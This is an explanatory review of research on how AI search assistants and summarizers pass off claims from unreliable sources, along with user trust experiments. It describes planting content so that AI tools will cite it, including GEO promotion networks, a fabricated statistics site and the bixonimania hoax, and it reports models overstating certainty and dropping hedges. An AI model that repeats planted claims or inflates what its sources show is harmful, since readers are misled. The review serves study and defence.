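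When Britannica and fan fiction disagreed, OpenAI's o3 almost always chose Britannica, so it could clearly tell them apart. Yet it copied from fan fiction almost every time nothing contradicted it, and in about half of its summaries. This makes laundering a worry, because often no other source contradicts a dubious claim, as with the advice to eat rocks.

Models could also state which source was better and then fail to rely on it. While planning one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that fan fiction is "creative writing, not a factual source". It then drafted a vague sentence about grants based on the story, and its final summary named the story's fictional Climate Resilience Grant Program. In another case, two real news articles with an inserted detail disagreed about the color of Colin Powell's shirt. Gemini called the Reuters article more trustworthy but still answered that it didn't know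 the color.

Models that reason at length before answering generally did better, while larger models often did no better than smaller ones in the same family. All the models relied on Reddit more than on the other unreliable sources. Reddit threads contain plenty of sound advice, so this isn't always a mistake, but the glue answer came from this kind of source.

The scoring for the summary task probably overstates the risk of laundering. A summary failed if it contained the unreliable document's detail, even if it credited the detail to fan fiction and so gave readers the source cue. The test also shows a model at most two relevant documents, far fewer than a real search might return. Companies have released newer models since both benchmarks, so these rates may not hold for today's assistants. The newest models in Learn2Discern were GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its results give some reason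 to expect later models to resist false claims better, but little reason to expect them to take more account of who made the claims.

### When sources contradict each other

To look more closely at disagreements between sources, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 openly available models pairs of tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, and the model had to choose between the two versions. They compared the probability that the model gave each version before and after they added sources to the tables. For example, a model might give one version a 50% probability with no sources, and 60% when that version came from a government agency and the other came from a social media user. Its preference for the government agency would then be 10 percentage points.

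The models preferred any source to none, and they ranked types of source in much the same order. Government agencies came first, then newspapers, with private individuals and social media users at the bottom. The models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, which is consistent with the influence of popularity in Learn2Discern.

Differences between the tasks may explain why these models ranked sources clearly, while Learn2Discern found that reliability hardly mattered. The facts here were invented, so the models had no earlier answer to keep. They also saw both sources at once, and a government agency differs from an anonymous account far more than one news site differs from another. The SMeL results fit this explanation, since models did much better when a good source directly contradicted a bad one.

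This preference reversed when Schuster and colleagues showed the social media user's table twice. All 13 models then favored it over the government's, although the second copy added no evidence. When the researchers instead listed two social media users above a single table, the models still preferred the government's. The models were apparently responding to repeated text, not to the number of people who agreed. Telling them to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Training one small model further and prompting it about credibility removed up to 79% of the effect.

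People also tend to believe claims they see repeatedly, which is called the illusory truth effect, but a summarizer can encounter all the repetition within one search. If several websites copy the same April Fools' story, the copies may outweigh a single official page that contradicts them. The experiment used neat tables and forced choices, so it can't show how often this happens in practice. However, adding an option for questions with no answer made little difference, because most models rarely selected it.

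Other experiments have found that a source's name can matter more than what it published. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, showed 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlets, and asked which had higher journalistic standards. Larger models especially had strong preferences, and telling models to ignore the source had little effect. Some preferences were sensible. In a similar test with research papers, models chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for health papers, but only 19% of the time for computer vision papers.

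In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) found the same kind of influence in models that read screenshots. They changed only the outlet's name at the top of a news article and measured how strongly a model favored "yes" when asked whether the source was credible. The model's ranking of eight outlets closely followed professional ratings (a correlation of 0.88), although it overrated the Daily Mail. A respected name could also outweigh warning signs in the article, which could make mistakes like citing Business Insider for the glue advice more likely.

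In these last two experiments, models had to judge standards or credibility, so an outlet's name was relevant. In Learn2Discern, they had to give a number, and the name hardly affected it. Models seem to have fairly good information about sources but to use it mostly when the question is about quality or when two sources conflict. A company therefore can't show that its assistant discounts bad sources just by asking the assistant to rate them. When Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which source was more credible, the answers significantly contradicted the models' own choices between conflicting facts in 38 of 195 comparisons.

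### How rewriting removes doubt

A model can choose an excellent source and still make the source's claims sound firmer or broader than they are. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original papers, looking for three ways a summary can broaden a finding.

Language models can omit the limits of a study's findings when they rewrite them. A trial found that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 omitted the dose, the duration and the comparison with a placebo, and called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients.

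A language model can turn a result about one group of people into a general rule by changing the tense. For example, a study reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat. ChatGPT wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" these heartbeats.

A language model can turn a finding into advice when it summarizes a paper. One paper described its results as supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet to prevent further heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach".

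Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained at least one such broad conclusion. The summaries contained them far more often:

| Summaries with a broad conclusion | Simple request | Told not to introduce inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model tested this way except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they didn't test this. Setting the models' randomness to zero reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, but many chat apps don't let users change that setting.

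Claude's apparent advantage is uncertain. Summaries from Claude 3.7 Sonnet had broad conclusions 40% of the time, twice the rate in the abstracts, and the difference only narrowly missed statistical significance. However, the whole table may exaggerate the harm. A change from "was associated" to "is associated" counts as a broader conclusion, though many readers would hardly notice it. Other research, which the comparison did not consider, may also have justified some of the broader claims.

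Physicians and other experts summarized the same papers for NEJM Journal Watch, and the conclusions in their summaries were not significantly broader than those in the original articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times higher in the AI summaries than in the experts'. If 20% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion (an invented figure), about 55% of the AI summaries would. These experts were writing for other doctors, and a university press office might exaggerate more. Other studies have found that both people and AI judges tend to prefer AI summaries to human-written ones, but *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) points out that AI judges may be biased toward their own output.

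One possible cause is that models rate sweeping statements more highly than people do. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compared ratings of claims such as "parental warmth is protective", which don't specify how many people they apply to. Language models rated these claims and other scientific conclusions more highly than scientists or the public did. Training may also contribute if human raters reward confidence over caution.

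### Later evidence on lost hedges

More recent studies used different measures, so they aren't exact replications, but most of them found a similar pattern. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) measured how certain a text sounds before and after a model rewrites it. Certainty changed in up to 75% of rewrites, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. In one example, a model turned a radiologist's tentative reading of a scan into a definite statement that lung disease was the cause.

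Repeated rewriting of medical text increased the tendency to raise certainty by another 13 to 20 percentage points by the fifth version. For scientific text, most of the change came in the first rewrite. The medical result is particularly concerning because assistants sometimes cite AI-written pages.

*Possible or Definite?* (2026) tested whether models preserve a doctor's uncertainty about a diagnosis. When models failed, they nearly always replaced the hedge with a definite statement rather than making a slight shift, such as from "possible" to "probable". A prompt designed to prevent this raised three models' scores for preserving uncertainty from 43–46% to 56–63%. Careful instructions can evidently help, even though a general request for accuracy backfired in Peters and Chin-Yee's study. The two studies used different models, texts and wording, so it isn't clear which difference explains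 the contrasting results.

Summaries may be especially likely to lose informal expressions of doubt. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined shortened transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos about health. Shortening mainly removed conversational hedges, while formal ones stayed at about the same rate or became slightly more common. A hesitant, rambling speaker could then come across as a careful expert. Forum posts also contain a lot of informal doubt, so summarizing them may remove more cues about the source than summarizing journal articles does.

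Rewriting can weaken claims as well as strengthen them. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) examines cases of weakening and checks whether the author's original claim had enough support. An unnecessary hedge can also mislead readers, for instance by making a well-established treatment sound experimental.

Summaries can weaken attributions as well as hedges. "A trial of 40 patients found" might become "research shows", which makes one small study sound like a consensus. A checklist for grading summaries in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) treats this as a separate error. The checklist covers whether a summary credits claims to the same people or studies as the original, and whether it presents a preliminary finding as an established fact.

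Every summary leaves something out. *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* (Spitale and Germani, 2026) argues that the amount matters less than whether readers can recover what is missing. Someone who reads that dulaglutide is safe and effective can find the dose and the 26-week limit in the trial's abstract if the summary links to it, but they may not look, because a confident sentence gives them little reason to suspect that anything is missing.

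## Claims planted so that AI systems will repeat them

A joke on Reddit can reach an AI Overview by accident, but some people publish claims in the hope that an AI system will repeat them. They gain most when few readers would trust the page itself. In the earlier worked example, a summary of a forum post raised a reader's belief far more than the post did. A publisher that readers already trusted as much as the assistant would gain no credibility this way, though it might still reach more people.

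A page with planted claims doesn't need much of an audience, as long as a search system can find it. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced a Chinese network of accounts that post promotional articles for paying clients. The accounts present themselves as news outlets or experts, but those on the video platform Bilibili have a median of nine followers. All nine AI search tools the researchers tested still cited the network's articles.

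### Older routes through other outlets

People laundered information long before AI search. Klein, in *Hate Speech in the Information Age*, describes how search engines, political blogs and social networks can inadvertently turn hate speech into accepted knowledge, because the movements behind it gain legitimacy from the content their claims appear alongside. Arjomand, in *Information Laundering and Globalized Media*, explains that intelligence services and fake-news profiteers can launder "dirty information" much as criminals launder dirty money, by passing it through phony transactions until its origin looks legitimate.

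An intelligence service that plants a story through intermediaries has to get it into one outlet and then hope that a more reputable one picks it up. An editor along the way may refuse it. Readers can also see which outlet published the story and discount it, and a journalist can trace it back through dated articles. An AI assistant can take a claim from an unknown website to a reader in one step, without an editor. It also gives each answer privately, so people who could correct a false one may never see it.

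Some political groups run websites that look like local newspapers, and chatbots cite them. In September 2026 the company NewsGuard published an audit of 168 election answers from seven chatbots. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. A voter could see the publication's name and still not know who was behind it. The audit counted citations rather than false claims, and NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells labels that would identify these sites.

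### Paid recommendations

Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the business of making web content more likely to appear in AI answers. Some of it is ordinary marketing, but the vendor that Tang and colleagues studied doesn't tell readers that clients paid for its articles. The researchers attributed 466,357 promotional articles to 1,985 accounts on Bilibili and two other Chinese platforms. Of the articles for lesser-known clients, 17% promoted health products and 14% promoted financial services, where a bad recommendation can do real harm.

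The network's main format is a ranked list with the client at the top. When Tang and colleagues asked Baidu's Wenxin assistant to rank road-bike brands, two of three answers described a hierarchy of "one king and four queens". The "king" was a client the network had named in 1,185 articles. Of the 98 references behind Wenxin's answers, 51 had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles, so the apparent wide agreement came largely from one campaign.

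Between 4.5% and 20% of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve came from the network. The lower figure includes only pages by known network accounts, while the higher includes any page that mentions the client, which will include some genuine coverage. The researchers also asked eight of the tools about product categories in which 14 lesser-known clients compete. The answers mentioned the client 52% of the time and a leading brand in the same category 68% of the time.

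Nobody knows how often the tools would have named these clients without the articles, so the 52% doesn't measure the campaigns' effect. The articles targeted these questions, and the network's share of citations for ordinary questions is probably much lower. The researchers also had to infer which articles were paid promotion, except for two that they ordered for a fictitious company.

Readers who opened one of these articles might not have distrusted it, because each reads like a normal buying guide. The warning sign is that several accounts post about the same obscure brand on the same day. The summary may therefore remove few cues that would have led readers to discount the claim. Neither the article nor the summary tells them about the payment, so any laundering would have to come mainly from readers trusting the claim more because an AI system repeats it.

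In March 2026 a national consumer-rights broadcast in China showed a generative engine optimization (GEO) service getting major assistants to recommend a product that didn't exist. China's internet regulator then launched a campaign against the misuse of AI, and later named malicious GEO marketing as a form of data poisoning.

Similar lists appear in English-language answers. Search Engine Land's *There is a growing spam problem in Google AI Overviews* reports a complaint by the search consultant Lily Ray that Overviews cite companies' own rankings as evidence that those companies are the best. A reader on the company's website could see who had written the ranking, but an Overview that repeats only the verdict removes that reason for doubt.

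Estimates of how common this is come from firms that sell services in the same market, and the firms report different trends. Peec AI, a GEO company, found that roughly one in ten citations went to a self-promotional list between December 2025 and February 2026. The rate was about 10% for Perplexity and Google's AI Mode but 3.6% for ChatGPT, and Peec AI found no sign that the tools were correcting the problem. Seer Interactive, however, found that citations of lists fell by 30% from December to January. Seer counted lists of every kind, so citations of self-promotional lists could have held steady while citations of other lists fell.

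### Invented facts

*Publish stats, get cited* (Yesilyurt, 2026), also published by the vendor Peec AI, describes a website that Yesilyurt launched in March 2026, before he joined the company. The site contained 50,000 pages of made-up statistics about online business, and the whole project cost about $50. Google showed the pages at first, then almost stopped after two updates to its search system. ChatGPT kept using them, and seven months after the launch it was opening pages on the site about 72,000 times a month to answer users' questions.

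But ChatGPT had sent the site only a little over 10,000 visits since March, or about 1,400 a month. If both rates held steady, ChatGPT opened about 50 pages for every visit by a user. The ratio is rough, because ChatGPT may open several pages for one answer and use none of them, but it suggests that few people whose answers drew on the site visited it.

The made-up numbers then spread further. Yesilyurt reports that more than 330 other websites link to the site. KIberblick's *Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie* (2026) adds that the figures appeared in an academic paper, a Qatari financial group's investment research and an Indian business publication. A made-up number looks more credible when it is cited from an academic paper than from the original site. Yesilyurt attributes the spread mainly to ChatGPT, although some writers may have found the site through Google in its first weeks.

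Journalists and academics with no GEO product to sell have found similar results. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a blog post with invented facts about hot-dog eating. The OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) records that ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews soon repeated them as true. Futurism reports that Anthropic's Claude did not repeat them, and that the other tools sometimes noted the claims might be a joke until Germain edited the post.

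In another demonstration, Osmanovic Thunström and her colleagues invented an eye condition called bixonimania and wrote fake papers about it. One clue that the papers were fake was the sentence "this entire paper is made up", which NDTV quotes. Chatbots left out this explicit warning and described the condition as real. Researchers in India then published work in the journal Cureus that cited the fake papers, which Smithsonian Magazine takes as a sign that the researchers hadn't read them.

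These demonstrations probably exaggerate how easy it is to plant a claim on a familiar subject, because the only pages about an invented disease are those published by the people who made it up. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports an experiment that fits this explanation. Researchers posted about a made-up concept on websites that AI search tools cite, and four tools cited it within a week, but their posts on other topics mostly failed.

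According to The Donut (2026), Google told reporters that its ranking systems "keep results 99% spam-free", and OpenAI said it had taken steps to disrupt covert attempts to influence its tools. Even if Google's figure is right, it may offer little reassurance about the rare questions for which planted pages are most likely to appear. Chatbots changed their answers about bixonimania only after Osmanovic Thunström publicized the hoax.

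### Foreign propaganda

State propaganda is a different test, since other sources often contradict it. In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR published a comparison that it had carried out with NewsGuard. They wrote 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026, and put them to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot noticed the false premise. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, gives the totals:

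| Type of tool | Responses | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 180 | 12 | 6.7% |
| First page of search results | 120 | 18 | 15% |
| AI summaries above search results | 62 | No total given | Higher than for search results |

The chatbots debunked the narratives in about three-quarters of their answers and failed outright in only 12. Roughly a sixth of their answers did neither. The AI summaries also debunked most of the narratives, but the products differed sharply. Google's AI Overview appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and mostly got them right. Bing's summary appeared for fewer than half of the questions and failed on most of those. DuckDuckGo's results fell in between.

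The scoring was lenient toward search engines. A page of results failed only if all its relevant links gave false information, so a page with one accurate link passed even though a reader might have clicked on a false one. For hurried readers, the chatbots' advantage could therefore be larger than their measured lead.

The test doesn't explain why AI summaries did worse than chatbots. One likely reason is that a summary stays close to the search results beneath it, while a chatbot can search again or draw on what its model learned in training. Microsoft defended its summaries by saying they are grounded in search results, but grounding doesn't help if the results are false. The products also faced different questions, because each search engine decides when to show a summary. Bing's poor record rests on at most 14 summaries, which may have appeared for unusually hard questions.

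Google disputed the method, saying that many of the supposed failures still gave useful context and links, and that the queries were "rare". Rarity does limit the harm, but every new propaganda story starts out rare, and the first people to search for it may find little else. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, was more impressed by the chatbots. He told NPR that if three-quarters of students got such questions right with a search engine, "you would be ecstatic".

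Fact-checkers may be part of the reason models reject false claims. Abu-Fadel also describes research by Morgan Wack and others on false narratives that had little credible coverage. Models rejected 93% of the narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the rest. Fact-checkers may tend to choose claims that are easier to refute, so their articles may not explain the whole gap. If the articles do explain much of it, assistants will be least reliable in the days before a fact-check appears.

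In one elaborate case of laundering, a video impersonating the French magazine Le Point made a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France. Meta AI then credited the claim to Le Point itself, which had published no such claim.

In another test, reported in The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), four chatbots cited state-controlled outlets such as China's Global Times and Russia's RT in 35% of their answers about foreign policy. This result is less favorable than NPR's but compatible with it, because a chatbot can cite RT to show what the Russian government says, or even to refute it. Telling the reader that RT belongs to the state matters more than whether an answer names it.

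Some developers try to keep propaganda out of a model's training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes extra filtering of Russian-language text before training. The developers justify this partly by citing an audit in which ten chatbots repeated a Russian network's false narratives in about a third of answers. Such filtering can't stop an assistant from finding the network's pages when it searches the web.

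### NewsGuard's repetition rate

NewsGuard also regularly tests chatbots on false claims in the news. Its latest public rate appears to be from the January edition of its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), when 11 chatbots repeated ten false claims "more than 28%" of the time. NewsGuard repeated the test in May 2026, but the public page for that edition gives no rate and offers the report through a download form.

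The best-known figure in the series is an older one from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), which put the rate at 35% in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) connects the rise to two changes that also made chatbots more useful. They could now search the web, and they declined fewer questions, which gave them more chances to repeat falsehoods.

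Part of the rise may be noise. In NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), the repetition rate was 20%, and it rose 15 points the next month, almost as much as in the whole year. Each edition tests ten claims, so one claim that every chatbot repeats adds 10 points to the rate. Some editions also report a "fail rate", which includes non-answers and is easy to confuse with the repetition rate. It was 40% in June and 25% in July.

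Comparisons between products are based on even fewer answers. The Decoder reports that in August 2025, Claude repeated false claims 10% of the time, Gemini 16.67%, and Perplexity almost half the time, after debunking all of them a year earlier. If each chatbot answered 30 prompts, only two answers separated Claude from Gemini. Perplexity's decline is too large to dismiss as a difference of a few answers.

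The wording of the prompts also affects the rate. NewsGuard tests each claim with a neutral question about it, a leading request for more details as if it were true, and a malign prompt written as if by a user who wants help spreading it. To answer a leading prompt well, a chatbot has to contradict the user. The false premise may also steer its web search, much as loaded search terms changed Google's answers about 15-minute cities. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) found "acute fragility under imperfect prompts" in a separate audit of six chatbots.

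NewsGuard's headline rate combines all three kinds of prompt. In an invented example, a 28% average could mean that chatbots repeated the claim in response to 10% of neutral prompts, 24% of leading ones and 50% of malign ones. Only the first two rates would matter for laundering, because a user who asks for a false article already knows it is false. The rate for curious users could therefore be well below the headline figure, and the rate for people who half-believe a rumor could be closer to it.

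Language can also affect how often chatbots repeat such claims. In a NewsGuard test, chatbots repeated pro-China claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results because it offers data to AI companies and labels to readers, but its joint test with NPR was fairly favorable to chatbots.

### Repetition by machines and belief by readers

There is strong evidence that AI systems repeat planted claims about invented subjects and obscure products. The evidence is more mixed for propaganda that journalists have already exposed. Almost none of this evidence measures what readers believe.

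The clearest evidence that planted claims influenced people is the publications that reused them. Someone put Yesilyurt's figures into investment research, and someone cited the bixonimania papers. Those people trusted the claims enough to publish them, but they might have done the same if they had found the original page themselves. An author who cites a paper without reading it ignores its source cues, whether or not an AI was involved.

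*Hallucination by proxy in LLM-assisted differential diagnosis*, a French study, examined how doctors respond when a language model suggests a plausible disease that doesn't exist. Yamashita (2026), writing for the Japanese news site ITmedia, reports that 44% of trainee doctors trusted the suggestion. Medical training evidently gives limited protection against false claims stated confidently. But the false disease came from the AI, so the doctors had no original page to distrust, and the study can't measure laundering.

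*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) is closer to the situation of someone checking a rumor. A chatbot correctly identified 90% of false political headlines, but its verdicts did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. People believed false headlines more when the chatbot was unsure about them. If this holds for current assistants, the roughly one-sixth of NPR's chatbot answers that neither debunked a narrative nor failed outright could also do some harm.

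Companies' spending on GEO is weak evidence that it influences buyers. The companies presumably expect it to, but GEO vendors can show that a client's name appears in an answer far more easily than they can show that anyone believed the answer.

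## Whether readers trust AI answers and are moved by them

Researchers can ask people how much they trust an AI answer or measure whether reading one changes their opinions. People tend to say they trust AI answers slightly less than other text, but the answers still shift their opinions, sometimes without their noticing.

### The same words with and without an AI label

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested whether people trust a text less when they think an AI wrote it. In spring 2024, they showed 4,927 American adults nine searches, each with an answer from Google's AI. Some searches were practical, such as how often adults need vaccines, and others were political, such as whether more gun control would increase or reduce crime.

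One group learned that generative AI had written the answers. A second group read the same text laid out as an ordinary Google featured snippet and learned that AI had not written it. Four more groups saw the AI version with something added, such as links. Everyone rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and Li and Aral combined these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7. They also asked how willing participants were to share the answer with a friend.

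| Compared with a plain AI answer | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Same text, shown as an ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| Links to references | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Colors marking how certain each claim is | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Share of users who found such answers helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Explanation of how AI Overviews work | −0.01 | +0.01 |

People trusted the text 0.04 points more when they thought it was an ordinary search result, a tiny gap that may be due to chance. The standard test treated all 44,343 ratings as separate evidence, although each person gave nine. As a check, Li and Aral reshuffled people among the groups 500 times, and a gap this large appeared in about 27% of the shuffles. The effect on sharing was bigger and passed the same check. They treat sharing as a sign of confidence, but someone might believe an AI answer and still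 feel awkward about sending it to a friend.

This comparison resembles the part of the laundering experiment described earlier that isolates borrowed credibility. The AI label did not make Li and Aral's participants trust the answer more, and may have made them trust it slightly less. That is evidence against borrowed credibility, at least when the credibility comes from AI itself. However, both groups knew they were reading a Google result. If people believe an answer because it appears on Google's page, this would have affected both groups, and the experiment couldn't detect it.

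Participants may also have been less used to AI answers than people are now. The experiment ended weeks before Google opened AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, and about a third of participants had never used an AI search tool. Frequent users trusted the AI answers more, as did people with college degrees, people who worked in technology and Republicans. Any penalty for AI may therefore have shrunk as more people started using these tools, although publicity about mistakes such as the glue answer could have increased it.

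### Links raise trust, and warnings about particular claims lower it

Adding references raised trust by about twice as much as the AI label lowered it, so an AI answer with links scored slightly higher than the same text shown as an ordinary result. AI Overviews usually include links, so in practice people may trust them no less than ordinary results. But the comparison is slightly unfair to ordinary search, because real featured snippets also link to their sources, and the one in the experiment did not.

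Li and Aral also tested whether a bad link would lower trust. For seven of the questions, they made a second version of the answer in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Trust in the two versions differed by only 0.02 points, which could easily be chance. But most of the links in each answer still worked, and readers would usually have had to click on the bad one to notice it. The result therefore doesn't show that people would accept an answer whose references were all false.

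Two of Google's answers had faulty references before the researchers changed anything. One, about how governments fight inflation, recommended higher spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". References still significantly increased trust in this answer. They had no significant effect on trust in the answers about vaccines, climate change and gun control, perhaps because many people already had firm views on those subjects.

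If a link makes an answer more credible regardless of what it leads to, linking to a poor source could increase laundering. A reader might trust a claim more because it has a reference, without noticing that the reference is a forum. The experiment didn't include obviously disreputable sources, so it can't show whether seeing a disreputable source's name would cancel the trust that a link adds.

The colored highlighting worked differently because it marked particular claims. Green meant that Google had found content similar to the statement, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Some answers had both colors and others had only orange. Readers trusted the orange-only answers 0.34 points less than those with both. Li and Aral report that both versions reduced trust, but their figures imply that orange-only answers caused most of the drop. If the two versions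 were about equally common, highlighting in both colors barely reduced trust.

Readers had good reason to be more doubtful of the orange passages, since the researchers had found conflicting evidence about those claims online. But participants rated each answer as a whole, so they may have doubted the sound parts too. A company that wants people to trust its product has a reason to prefer links to orange highlighting.

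Reading general information about the technology did not, on average, change people's trust or willingness to share. This information was adapted from Google's own explanation and described both the benefits of AI Overviews and their limitations, including bias and mistakes in interpreting sources. However, people trusted answers 0.21 points less when told that only 5–35% of users had found such answers helpful than when told that 65–95% had. The researchers had picked these percentages at random.

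Participants' trust scores were also a poor guide to their behavior. Participants who had more trust in an answer clicked slightly more and spent slightly less time on the page, but trust accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation in either. We can therefore infer little about how people use AI from a survey that finds them wary of it.

### Distrust that falls on true claims too

An AI label protects readers only if it makes them more skeptical of false claims than of true ones. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which people judged both true and false headlines to be less accurate when a label credited them to AI instead of a human.

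A more recent experiment suggests that labeling text as AI-generated can do harm. In China, 433 people rated eight health posts written by GPT-4, four of them true and four based on debunked rumors. Each post appeared at random with or without a red notice that an AI had generated it. The notice lowered the credibility of true posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of false ones. It therefore reduced truth discernment, the gap between people's belief in true claims and in false ones. People with a more negative view of AI marked the true posts down further.

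The researchers suggest that readers associate AI with objectivity, which makes a false claim that sounds factual more convincing, but also with a lack of human expertise, which makes a careful explanation less convincing. But the red notice may simply have distracted readers or made them less sure of their judgment. Either would move both sets of ratings toward the middle of the scale, because the researchers had deliberately chosen true posts that a test audience found convincing and false ones that it found unconvincing. The study also used only four false posts, so the result may not hold for other rumors.

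Spearing and colleagues mention a study of unlabeled tweets in which people were better at recognizing true tweets when an AI had written them than when a person had, but worse at recognizing false ones. This may be because AI text is easier to read and people mistake this ease for a sign of accuracy. If so, a summarizer could make a dubious claim more believable just by rewriting it clearly, even for a reader who doesn't know that an AI was involved.

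### A misleading article under two names

To see whether distrust of AI limits its influence, Spearing and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,223 Americans in total. In both, participants read a misleading article in favor of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. ChatGPT had written it, with some editing by the researchers. Some participants saw ChatGPT named as the author, and others saw an unknown person, Alex Kennedy. The instructions repeated the author's name twice in bold. After a one-minute word puzzle, participants rated their agreement with seven statements about the theory.

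In both experiments, people who had read the article agreed with the theory more than people who had read an unrelated or neutral text. The size of the effect can be worked out from the reported test results:

| Effect of the misleading article, in standard deviations | ChatGPT named as author | Alex Kennedy named as author |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | About 0.64 | About 0.45 |
| Second experiment | About 0.85 | About 0.66 |

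Neither difference between the two authors was statistically significant. If there is a real difference, people probably believed ChatGPT more than the other author.

Spearing and colleagues also tried to make people more skeptical by having some participants in both experiments first read a passage explaining that AI systems can reflect human biases and make things up. The longer version in the second experiment warned that AI systems can invent statistics, quotes and studies. This applied directly to the article in that experiment, which included a made-up professor who had presented made-up research at a made-up conference. In both experiments, the passage reduced trust in AI-generated information in general but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence. The second experiment showed a hint of an effect (0.25 standard deviations), but it could have been chance.

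The researchers suspect that participants became more wary but didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with the arguments. This would be a common problem in AI search, since people often ask about unfamiliar subjects. The first experiment tested the shorter warning that ChatGPT displayed at the time, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info". It appeared after the article and had no detectable effect on trust or influence.

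A specific correction worked better. In the second experiment, some participants learned after reading the article that fact-checkers had found its evidence largely incorrect, and they also read some criticisms of the theory. This reduced the article's influence by 0.36 standard deviations. Participants who received both the correction and the passage about AI no longer had clearly different views from people who had never read the article. Distrust of the source seems to have helped once people also had a reason to doubt the content.

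These results are evidence against the views that readers protect themselves and that a general warning is enough. But they don't show that AI makes claims unusually persuasive. An unknown person's name gives readers little reason to trust or distrust an article, so the experiments suggest only that people treat AI roughly as they would a stranger. The experiments didn't test an author whom readers already considered unreliable.

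### Opinions after reading a summary

In April 2025, Xu, Dash and colleagues showed 2,004 Americans an imitation page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food (*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, 2025). Each page had 12 results in random order, with four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. This team is different from the Xu and colleagues who audited AI Overviews.

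Some participants saw only these results. Others also saw a 100-word AI summary, either at the top of the page or in the middle. The researchers had told GPT-4o to write about only the benefits or only the harms, using nothing beyond the results. A person who read the summary about the benefits of raw milk could therefore find the case against raw milk on the same page.

People's opinions still moved toward the summary. Compared with no summary, summaries about benefits made attitudes 0.38 points more favorable on a six-point scale, and summaries about harms made them 0.40 points less favorable. Each shift was about a quarter of a standard deviation. If opinions follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a summary about benefits had a more favorable view than about 60% of those who saw no summary. Summaries about harms also affected what people intended to do and which policies they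 supported, while those about benefits had no significant effect on either.

Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes somewhat more than summaries in the middle. Summaries about benefits had a stronger effect on people who knew little about the subject and on people who trusted AI more. The first result resembles the finding from persuasion research that source credibility matters most to people with little knowledge and no prior opinion. Neither knowledge of the subject nor trust in AI significantly affected how much summaries about harms changed attitudes, so general distrust of AI was not a dependable defense.

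The summaries contained no new information, so people must have responded to their choice of claims, to seeing some claims twice, or to the AI's authority. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Participants with a summary spent about as long on the page as those without one, which Xu, Dash and colleagues take as a sign that both groups paid similar attention. But people who read the summary may have spent less time on the results, and so seen less of the other side.

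This effect is related to laundering, but here the summary hid disagreement rather than a bad source. The researchers gave every result a made-up web address, such as factcenter.com, to stop the reputation of real websites from influencing people, so readers had no bad source to discount. Real Overviews aren't normally instructed to present one side, so a typical one would probably change opinions less, but a summary that happened to draw on one-sided pages could have a similar effect.

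### Influence that shoppers didn't notice

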